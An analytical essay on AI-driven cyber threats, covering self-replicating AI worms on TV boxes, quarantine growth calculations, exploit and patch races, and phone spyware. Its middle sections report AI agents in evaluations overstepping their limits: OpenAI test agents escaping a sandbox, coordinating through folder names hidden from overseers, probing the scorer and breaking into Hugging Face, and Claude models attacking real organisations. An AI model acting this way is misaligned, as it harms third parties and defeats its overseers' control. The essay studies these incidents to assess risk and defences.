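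Forty H100 chips would give an AGI very little computing power for following everybody's thoughts and actions. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best. If a human-level system needs 10¹⁴, as Karnofsky assumes, 40 chips could run at most 400 such systems, or one for every 20 million people. The boxes could not analyse even their own households' data in any useful depth.

The real output would probably be lower, because the 15 test boxes shared a fast local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so each copy would have to span many homes. If every token passed through 15 boxes in turn, with a 50-millisecond delay at each step, that would add 0.75 seconds to the 2.6 seconds a token took in the test. If the boxes had to exchange data more often, the slowdown would be much greater.

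Setting up each new copy also takes a long time. At the speed of the TV boxes, Anthropic estimates 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting 2 million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per device. But the agents would work in parallel, and 133,000 copies would finish that work in 17 days.

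Tom's Hardware also argues that transferring such large files would make the worm very easy to detect. But each box would need only its share of the weights, about 0.9 gigabytes, which is less than many films. One download of that size would hardly stand out on a streaming device. An infected home that sent the weights to many others would be easier to notice. If the boxes instead downloaded the weights from a public website, the site's operator could remove the file or report who was downloading it.

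### Growth against cleaning

People have time to remove a worm that takes days to double. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports that Zhou and Freeman suggest quarantine by internet providers as one defence, citing the Mirai quarantine study. Combining their work with that study gives a rough idea of how much quarantine would help.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days if nobody removes any. The growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 3 = 0.2310 per day. In the study, 92% of quarantined customers were clean after 14 days, so 8% were still infected. If each infection has the same chance of ending every day, the removal rate is −ln(0.08) ÷ 14 = 0.1804 per day. Net growth is therefore 0.0506 per day, and the number of copies doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.0506 = 13.7 days.

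| Cleaning | Removal rate per day | Doubling time | From 1 copy to 133,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 days | 51 days |
| As among customers who heard nothing (74% clean after 14 days) | 0.096 | 5.1 days | 87 days |
| As among quarantined customers (92% clean) | 0.180 | 13.7 days | 233 days |

The last column assumes that the worm does not run short of vulnerable devices, so real growth would be slower towards the end. On these assumptions, quarantine would delay the worm by about five months compared with no notice, but would not stop it. The delay may be long enough for a manufacturer to send out a patch or for police to trace the first infections.

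Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. A worm that doubles more slowly than every 3.8 days would shrink under quarantine. The larger model needs 71 to 150 hours to set up one new copy, so without shortcuts it could double about every three days at best, and its typical doubling time might be too slow for the worm to survive. Half the quarantined customers were clean within 26 hours, much sooner than a constant removal rate implies, which also favours the defenders.

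But the provider in the study knew of only about a tenth of the infected addresses. If providers quarantined only a tenth of the homes an AI worm infected and the rest cleaned up at the slower rate, the number of infections would double about every 5.4 days, almost as fast as with no quarantine.

The table does not account for a weakness of splitting a model among many homes, which is that a copy stops working when it loses any of its 15 boxes. At the removal rate for customers who heard nothing, a copy would lose its first box after about 17 hours on average, or about 9 hours under quarantine. The worm would need spare boxes that hold the same parts of the model, and the estimate of 133,000 copies includes none. A capable system could manage spares, but each one would reduce the number of copies that the botnet can run.

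### Differences between devices

The variety of devices on the internet gives it some protection from worms, as it did against Mirai and Kimwolf. A worm with a fixed set of exploits can infect only some kinds of device, which keeps N, the ceiling in the growth equation, low.

The experiment by Guan and colleagues weakens this protection considerably. In a single run, their worm broke into Linux, Windows and IoT machines by different routes, and when one method failed, it tried another. For such a worm, N includes every reachable device with a weakness that the model can find. N still excludes devices without such a weakness, but the experiment had none of these. Variety alone is therefore a poor defence against an adaptive worm, but up-to-date patches and barriers between parts of a network should still work.

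Michael Bailey, a co-author of the 2017 Mirai study, thinks less of this is new. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he told Engadget that Mirai already ran on different kinds of devices and chips, though each new kind needed some human work. AI could automate that work, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. He expects AI to change the costs of attack and defence without enabling new kinds of attack. Cost greatly affects how many devices are within reach. Nobody pays a programmer to write an exploit for an obscure oven that sold 5,000 units, but a worm might write one if the attempt costs its operator nothing.

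The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes a related argument from Anthropic, that small agents "may be much more willing than human attackers" to compromise a large part of the world's IoT devices. A worm that uses the devices to run itself would gain from each additional one, unlike the criminals behind earlier botnets, so the shares of devices that Kimwolf and XCPE captured may be a poor guide to how far it would spread.

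Bailey also objects that the exploit in Anthropic's network test was trivial. It was, but it was also quite realistic for this class of device, since Kimwolf got into TV boxes through the same debugging function, which was open without a password. The test was less realistic in letting the agent reach all the devices directly, without a home router in between. A more intelligent worm might get past the router in ways that Kimwolf's operators couldn't, but none of the three experiments tested this.

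### Stolen computing power

Rob T. Lee cited the cost of models and hardware as an argument against the idea of an AI swarm. That cost could restrain a swarm, because a company that rents out computing power can cut off access if the bill goes unpaid or the company notices abuse. A company that offers an AI model over the internet can likewise refuse dangerous requests or close the account.

Guan's worm avoided this constraint inside the test network by running an open-weight model on stolen GPUs, so there was no account to close and each new infection cost the attacker nothing. The supply of GPUs still limited it, since every copy on a smaller device depended on one. A worm on the open internet would have the same problem. Going by Anthropic's figures, five stolen servers with eight H100s each would give it as much computing power as 2 million TV boxes. Such servers would be far more attractive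 targets, but they are expensive, and their owners are likely to notice unauthorized use.

The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned future worms could target data-centre processors, though its experiments did not demonstrate this. The company also expects later versions to steal API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a commercial AI model. A worm with a stolen key could use a far stronger model than any that fits on a TV box, and the customer would pay for it. But the worm would then depend on the provider, which can see its requests and cancel the key.

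A worm could also need less computing power if, as Tom's Hardware suggests, ordinary code handled routine infections and an AI model stepped in only when something unexpected happened. At 0.39 tokens per second, 150 hours of set-up is at most about 210,000 tokens. If the model had to do that much work once for each *kind* of device, rather than once for each device, a thousand kinds would take 210 million tokens. An H100 would write them in about two days at the 1,300 tokens per second that Anthropic's comparison implies. This counts only the set-up and assumes that every attempt succeeds, so breaking in could take much longer. Still, computing power is a serious limit mainly for a worm that has to run a model on every device it infects, and much less so for an AI system that controls simple programs from a few good machines.

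### How soon a complete worm could work

Zhou and Freeman project that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They base this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of general ability. Reaching GLM-5.2's score would not guarantee the same skill at this task, and even a model with that skill would run very slowly on a TV box. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027, though he thinks Anthropic may know more than he does.

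Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that a small model running on cheap TV boxes is no security crisis, and Anthropic writes that nobody has a full rogue replicator yet. His criticism applies less well to the Toronto worm, because its makers sell no AI models and it broke into other machines and ran on stolen GPUs. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks it is reasonable to consider AI models that spread by themselves, but warns against treating Anthropic's scenario as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

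## Servers: the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

The worms in these experiments ran on closed networks that researchers had built for them. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the working servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for people to download. A server is a computer that stores data or runs programs for other computers. OpenAI was testing the agents when they got out of the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

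The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that it made errors in the analysis, some of which probably remain.

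### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment with no direct internet access and no intended way to contact other agents.

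Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had trained the main model, an unreleased research model, to be persistent, so agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass.

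The agents could all install software from one internal package server, which did not isolate its users from one another. On 8 July an agent found that it could create folders there that the others could see, and it began using the folder names as messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

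The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI did not run that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Hundreds of capable agents spent days working on the problem of a nonexistent check because they could not see how OpenAI had set up the test.

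### What the agents reached

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability in the package server. They entered Hugging Face by combining login keys that users had left exposed online with flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets. Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of its files, and that afternoon another agent ran commands on a company server. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one.

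They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also collected keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

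The damage could have spread much further because many people download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines. An intruder who altered a popular model might reach every machine that runs it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or software packages. One agent submitted a draft change to the company's private code, but the change never became part of its software. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, thinks the agents were mapping out what they could do rather than trying to break things.

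The agents were inefficient. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that they took 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about 160 an hour, and that most of these actions failed. The agents used old techniques, and their endurance impressed security researchers more than the techniques did.

### How the attack ended

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out suspicious activity, detected the attack but did not raise the alarm strongly enough to bring in staff quickly. The company shut the agents out on 13 July.

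By then most of them had already stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents went silent at once, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not expected to exhaust their budgets together. We can learn little from the attack about how far the agents could have gone, because it seems to have lost its coordinators by accident.

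Several of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen keys no longer worked. One guessed that an overloaded server was causing the errors and decided to wait. A cancelled key is useless to any thief, however intelligent, and the thief needs another way in. On 19 July, agents from another research model found one inside OpenAI's own network. Earlier agents had left behind a secret key for creating administrator passes, and the new agents used it to regain control of the package server. To end an intrusion, the owner has to find every key the intruder copied and every program the intruder installed.

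OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. After an alert on 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run but saw no need to end the run. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the package server. They replaced the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company failed to act on. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face shut them out and four days after it announced the break-in.

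OpenAI then stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down the research model. It could do this because the agents were running on its own computers. Amodei's persistent botnet would have to survive this kind of shutdown, so the agents would need computing power that OpenAI did not control.

### A capable swarm or a careless test

Many security specialists blame the people who ran the test. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence. In the same report, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do, in a very lax sandbox. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need access to the package server at all. Schneier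 compared the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and asked why OpenAI is not facing criminal charges.

Others think this misses the point. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the attack implies, though its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately.

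Part of the dispute is about whether the agents went "rogue". Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey rejects the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, because the agents were carrying out a task and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts it in a limited sense, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Their disagreement matters little for the question of access, because a server is just as compromised if the intruder only wanted a better test score.

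Negligence explains the agents' escape from OpenAI's sandbox better than their break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed its filters, given many agents the same login and let a test run continue after an alert. Hugging Face was running an ordinary commercial service and had not agreed to any test, and the agents found flaws that its staff had missed. Still, Kyle Ryan of the security firm Pensar called the result "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense", according to The Next Web, and the weak alarm supports his view.

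But defensive failures are common. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that such openings are now so easy to find that an AI system can discover them by accident. An attacker who can get into any carelessly run server therefore has access to a great many. The attack is much weaker evidence that an attacker could get into well-run servers, where a single stolen key gives access to less and alarms alert staff.

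OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments after the attack, its models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software that customers use. This is reassuring about accidents with ordinary products, but someone who wants to attack servers would leave out those precautions.

The agents' noisy behavior is also weak evidence that future attacks would be easy to detect. Nico Waisman of the security firm XBOW pointed out that the agents had no reason to be quiet because nobody had asked them to be. A more capable system trying to avoid detection could make fewer, better-chosen attempts.

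### Claude's attacks on real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins by Claude models at three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. In all four cases, Claude had been working on a hacking exercise and had been told there was no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

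Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python users install software from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to end its task.

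No agents worked together in these cases. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a closer review, the company concluded that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were not. When it recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Better training may reduce such accidents, but it would not stop someone from using a similar model to attack on purpose.

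### One supplier, many machines

The package that Mythos 5 uploaded reached 15 systems because their owners, or programs acting for them, downloaded it. Some servers are much more valuable to an intruder than household devices because they can spread code in the same way. A software maker's update server can send code to millions of machines that are set up to install it, and firewalls let the code through because the machines requested it. Other servers hold records of messages, purchases and locations that companies have already collected, so an intruder could learn about millions of people without breaking into their phones.

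On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from one supplier, the security company CrowdStrike, crashed Windows computers around the world. The software it updated runs deep inside the operating system, and the computers often crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, 14 times as many as Mirai had at its peak.

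Those 8.5 million were less than 1% of all Windows computers, so even this supplier reached only a small part of the world's devices. The disruption was so great because large organisations depended on those computers. Counting devices therefore understates the harm an attacker could do by disabling a few important ones, even though the attacker would control little of the world's equipment.

CrowdStrike also gained no control over the computers it disabled. Many could not receive a repair over the network, so technicians had to fix them by hand. To control them, an attacker would have to send an update that kept working unnoticed.

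Spies did this in 2020 by altering an update from SolarWinds, whose software manages networks. About 18,000 customers installed the altered version, and the spies went undetected for months. But the US government found that they had used the access to break into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Each further break-in creates traffic and gives another security team a chance to find the altered code. An AI system could handle far more victims at once than a team of spies, but it would still risk discovery. If any one customer finds the code, the supplier can warn all the others and send out a clean version, which can end the access everywhere.

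### The race between exploits and patches

An attacker who can't get into a supplier can still look for flaws in the software that many servers run. AI models have become good at this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The OpenAI agents found several previously unknown flaws in the package server.

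Criminals use AI in the same way. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

By November, Google had evidence that at least one attacker could turn a patch into an attack without needing a person to do it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that investigators found an exposed server running a group of AI agents. The agents compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the maker had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it. Google's finding covers one operation and concerns known flaws in common software, but this automation removes the days or weeks of skilled work that used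 to give owners time to install a patch.

Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The 2025 average fits the yearly total of 90 in SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). If the average were still 8, chance alone would very rarely produce 22 in a month, although one attacker often uses several flaws together, which makes monthly counts uneven. The count does not show how many of the exploits AI helped to write, and it includes only discovered exploits, so better detection would also raise it.

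A simple calculation shows what faster exploits change. Suppose that owners install a patch at a steady rate, so that the share of machines without it halves every h days. If attackers have a working exploit t days after the patch comes out, the share of machines still open to them is

share = 2^(−t/h)

| Time for half the machines to install the patch | Exploit after 14 days | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 1 hour |
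|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 3 days | 4% | 79% | 99% |
| 5 hours | almost 0% | 4% | 87% |

These patching times are only examples, but the pattern holds for other times too. Faster exploits make little difference to owners who take a month to patch, because they were already exposed to slower attackers, but owners who take three days lose most of their protection. They would have to install patches within hours to get back to 4%. Even that doesn't help against a zero-day, so owners then depend on barriers between parts of the network, on keys that each give access to very little, and on noticing the intruder.

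Additional intelligence helps an attacker less and less in exploiting a flaw before owners patch it. Once an exploit is ready within a day, an even faster attacker gains at most two percentage points among the slow owners. From then on, the outcome depends mostly on how long owners take to install a patch. A company like Google can move quickly, but according to the Associated Press report, small companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years.

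### The defenders' advantages

Software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws. After the attack, OpenAI reported the flaws in the package server to JFrog, the company that makes it. JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities in the release notes for its new version (Willison, 2026). A maker can also search its code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the maker missed, and every new version may contain some.

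AI also helps defenders after a break-in. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. Filters meant to hold back attackers can therefore slow down defenders too, while attackers can avoid them by using an open-weight model.

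Current attack tools are easy to notice. Google's investigators found that they sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code, though the investigators expect them to become stealthier. AI also produces exploits that don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the web programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of these useless exploits appeared online. Security teams had to check each one, which took time they needed for real attacks.

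Installing patches automatically, within hours, would help defend against faster exploits. But automatic installation is also why CrowdStrike's update spread so quickly, and an intruder in a supplier's network would benefit from the same speed. Suppliers can reduce this risk by first sending an update to a small group of machines and checking for problems. A one-day trial would catch many faulty updates and some malicious ones, but it would leave all the other machines exposed for that day to an attacker who can turn a patch into an exploit in an hour.

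## Phones: Pegasus and other spyware

An intruder will learn far more about what someone thinks from that person's phone than from a TV box or a company's server. The phone goes wherever its owner goes, has a microphone, and holds messages, photos and searches. It is also much harder to break into than a TV box. Governments have paid millions of dollars for the ability to break into phones, and until recently they used it on very few people.

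### What Pegasus can collect

The best-known phone spyware is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Researchers first identified it in 2016, after Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious links by text message and sent them to the researchers instead of opening them. On an infected phone, Pegasus can copy messages, emails, photos, contacts and passwords, track the phone's location, and switch on the microphone and camera. End-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because messages are readable on the phone itself.

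An infected phone's microphone can also pick up conversations that never pass through a network. The surveillance Amodei describes would need many recording devices. Infected phones can serve as these devices, and their owners keep them charged and carry them from room to room.

Keeping access is harder. Amnesty International found in 2021 that recent versions of Pegasus usually disappeared when the phone restarted. The operator could infect the phone again as long as the vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

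### Getting in without a click

Early Pegasus attacks required the phone's owner to open a link. Zero-click attacks work without this because phones process some data before the owner does anything. For example, a messaging app may prepare a preview of an incoming picture, and a call has to reach the app before the phone can ring. If the program that handles this data has a flaw, an attacker can take control of the program by sending it harmful data. A home router offers little protection because the phone keeps a connection open to the messaging service so that messages can arrive at any time.

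One flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone, because the phone has several layers of protection. Each app runs in its own compartment and cannot read other apps' data. The phone checks where code comes from before running it. Memory protection makes it harder for an attacker to turn a programming error into control of the program. A separate security chip guards the keys to stored data and slows down passcode guessing. The chip mainly stops people who have stolen a locked phone, because once the owner unlocks it, the phone decrypts data for normal use and spyware can read that data without stealing the keys.

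An attacker therefore usually needs a chain of exploits, for example one to take over an app, one to get out of the app's compartment and one to control the operating system. A single patch can break the chain. Suppose a chain has four exploits, each with a 90% chance of surviving a month of updates. The chance that all four survive the month is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At that rate, half of such chains would fail within about seven weeks, while half of single exploits would last more than six months.

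Attackers can often repair a broken chain by swapping in another flaw of the same kind. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, all known spyware chains against iPhones exploit memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or change memory it should not touch. Apple introduced a defence, also called Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It marks pieces of memory with secret tags, and the processor blocks any access with the wrong tag. Apple's in-house attackers tried to rebuild real spyware chains for the new phones and could not get any to work, even with new flaws. Apple was testing its own product, however, and it acknowledges that a few rare flaws survive. Older iPhones lack the hardware for the tags.

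Owners of older phones can switch on Lockdown Mode, which Apple introduced in 2022. It restricts message attachments and some web features, leaving attackers fewer ways in. Coruna, a kit of iPhone exploits, stops running if it detects this mode, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). But the restrictions make the phone less convenient, so Lockdown Mode is better suited to people who expect an attack than to general use.

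### What spyware costs

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO Group revealed some details of how widely the company's spyware was used and what it cost. In spring 2019, NSO's customers targeted about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp calls. A court exhibit lists 1,223 victims in 51 countries, including 456 in Mexico. According to trial testimony, the standard price for European governments was $7 million for a system that could watch 15 phones at a time, or about $470,000 per phone.

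Brokers also buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them to governments. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a chain that worked on iPhones. Another broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024, and a year later a company in the United Arab Emirates advertised $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone by text message. The higher offers suggest that chains became harder to build, though growing demand could also have raised them. These offers predate the strongest AI models, so they can't show whether AI has since made exploits cheaper.

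The price of $470,000 per phone is a poor guide to the cost of attacking everyone, because an exploit is software and using it again costs almost nothing. At that price, watching all of the roughly five billion smartphones in use would cost $2.3 quadrillion, about 20 times the yearly output of the world economy. But if a $20 million exploit worked on all of them, it would cost 0.4 cents per phone. NSO's customers pay for a secret exploit, which stays useful partly because so few people use it.

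### From spies to criminals

In September 2025, Apple wrote that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded. An exploit kit called Coruna soon made that claim out of date. It contains 23 exploits in five complete chains, for iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw parts of it in February 2025, used by a surveillance company's customer. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that opened the page.

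The Coruna kit compromised at least 42,000 devices, according to The CyberWire. The security firm iVerify called this the first time criminals had been observed mass-exploiting phones with tools that a state had probably built. CyberScoop reported that the kit may have come from a leaked US government framework.

A second kit, DarkSword, attacks newer software. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a version appeared on the public code-sharing site GitHub within a week (Help Net Security, *An Instagram ad was all it took*, 2026). An advertisement that loaded while one person scrolled through Instagram began the attack on their iPhone. Other criminals exploited expired web addresses from which online shops still loaded code. The websites in that network received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but the researchers did not report how many phones were infected. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan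 and Stein, 2026) describes a separate operation that used more than 480 advertising domains and targeted people in over 47 countries.

These criminals mainly want money. Coruna's final program searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and sent back the text it found. A similar program could search for phrases that express opinions.

Spies also continue to single out individuals. On 30 October 2026, Apple began warning people in 99 countries that spyware might have targeted them, according to Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple*. One recipient was the Lebanese documentary maker Radwan Mortada, whom Pegasus operators had already targeted in 2017 and 2021. The warnings do not show whether an attack succeeded.

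### The share of phones infected

The 1,400 phones from the lawsuit and the 42,000 from Coruna are 0.0009% of five billion smartphones. The true share must be higher, but how much higher depends on which indirect evidence we use. In 2022, NSO told the European Parliament that its customers targeted at most 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. iVerify conservatively estimates 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer iPhones that it monitors, according to Help Net Security. The last row of the table assumes that this rate holds for all iPhones and that 1.4 billion are in use.

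| What the figure covers | Phones | Share of all smartphones |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of Pegasus through WhatsApp, spring 2019 | 1,400 | 1 in 3.6 million |
| Known Coruna infections | 42,000 | 1 in 119,000 |
| NSO's maximum of 13,000 targets a year, over ten years | 130,000 | 1 in 38,000 |
| iVerify's rate applied to all iPhones | 1.5 million | 1 in 3,300 |

The two Pegasus figures count targets. The operators may have failed to infect some of them or may have targeted some more than once. The iVerify figure is probably the least reliable. iVerify sells protection against spyware, and people who install a security app may be more careful than others or have more reason to fear an attack.

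Known cases undercount infections because hardly anyone has a phone examined and the evidence disappears. Some traces of DarkSword last only a short time, and a restart or update can erase them. The researchers knew of no case where Apple had warned the owner of a phone on which they confirmed DarkSword or Coruna. Even so, all four figures are far below the share of phones that the claim about AGI requires.

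### The WeChat worm

Both kits can infect a phone only when it loads a web page or an advertisement. A worm that spreads through calls could reach its victims much faster. The security company Calif used AI to help build one for WeChat, an app with more than a billion users, most of them in China. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an Android phone called an iPhone and took over its WeChat account while the iPhone was still ringing. The iPhone then called a second Android phone and did the same. The victim does not have to answer, though declining the call stops that attempt.

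The worm took over accounts, which let it read and send messages and make calls, but it would have needed further exploits to control the rest of the phone. It could call only people on the account's friend list, which is a weak barrier because each captured account provides a new list.

Calif says it found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, and the worm took another week. Its timeline shows 19 days from the engineers' first look at the flaw to the finished worm, including several days when WeChat had banned their accounts. Even 19 days is fast for work that Calif says once took a larger team months. But Calif's chief executive said the AI needed continuous human supervision, according to MDZ's *Crean con inteligencia artificial un “artefacto” capaz de vulnerar cuentas de WeChat*.

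Vinh Nguyen, a former official of the US National Security Agency, estimated that such a worm could have reached hundreds of millions of phones within hours. Doubling every five minutes would be fast enough, since 28 doublings turn one infected account into 268 million in 2 hours and 20 minutes. Real growth would slow as friends called people who already had the worm. Tencent, which runs WeChat, might also notice the surge and block calls, since it controls the app's servers.

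Tencent eventually stopped the exploit on its servers. The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk* quotes the company as saying that users did not need to update anything and that it had no evidence of real attacks. Calif reported the flaw on 24 July and confirmed on 28 August that the fix covered everyone. Those five weeks would have been plenty of time for a worm that spreads in hours, although Tencent would presumably have acted faster during an outbreak.

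### Cheap exploits against central updates

The WeChat worm supports the argument that AI will make exploits cheap enough to use on everyone. If a small team can do in weeks what used to take months, attackers no longer have to save their exploits for ministers and journalists. The main counterargument is that Apple and Google can fix a flaw on most phones within weeks of learning about it, which the makers of cheap TV boxes cannot do.

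The more phones an operator infects with an exploit, the more likely Apple and Google are to learn about it. Suppose one infection in 10,000 leads a researcher to the exploit. An operator who infects 15 phones then has a 0.15% chance of having the exploit discovered, while one who infects 42,000 has a 98.5% chance. The Coruna exploit kit fits this pattern. Google's researchers had only parts of it while spies were using it selectively, and recovered all of it once criminals used it widely. In one case, the criminals had left the exploits unscrambled, with their internal names.

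But many phones remain vulnerable long after an exploit is exposed. Apple fixed the newest browser flaw used by Coruna in January 2024, nearly two years before the criminals' campaign. Compare the Cloud reports an estimate by iVerify and the security firm Lookout that 220 million to 270 million iPhones were still running vulnerable versions of iOS in March 2026. That would be 16% to 19% of 1.4 billion iPhones. Exposure increased the risk to these phones, because anyone could now download DarkSword. Updates vary even more across Android phones, because Google relies on many manufacturers to deliver them, and some stop supporting cheap models after a few years.

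App companies have started pressing owners who don't update. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, warned on 27 November that attackers were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale", though Infobae's *Telegram avisó a usuarios de iPhone que los teléfonos sin actualizar están* (2026) notes that he gave no figures and Apple had not confirmed the claim. Three days later, WhatsApp announced that it would require everyone with a vulnerable iPhone to update within the coming weeks, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026). The requirement could reach many owners who ignore Apple's reminders, but it can't patch phones that Apple no longer supports, which Live Hindustan's *WhatsApp भेज रहा सिक्योरिटी अलर्ट, iOS यूजर्स तुरंत करें ये काम* describes as the most exposed.

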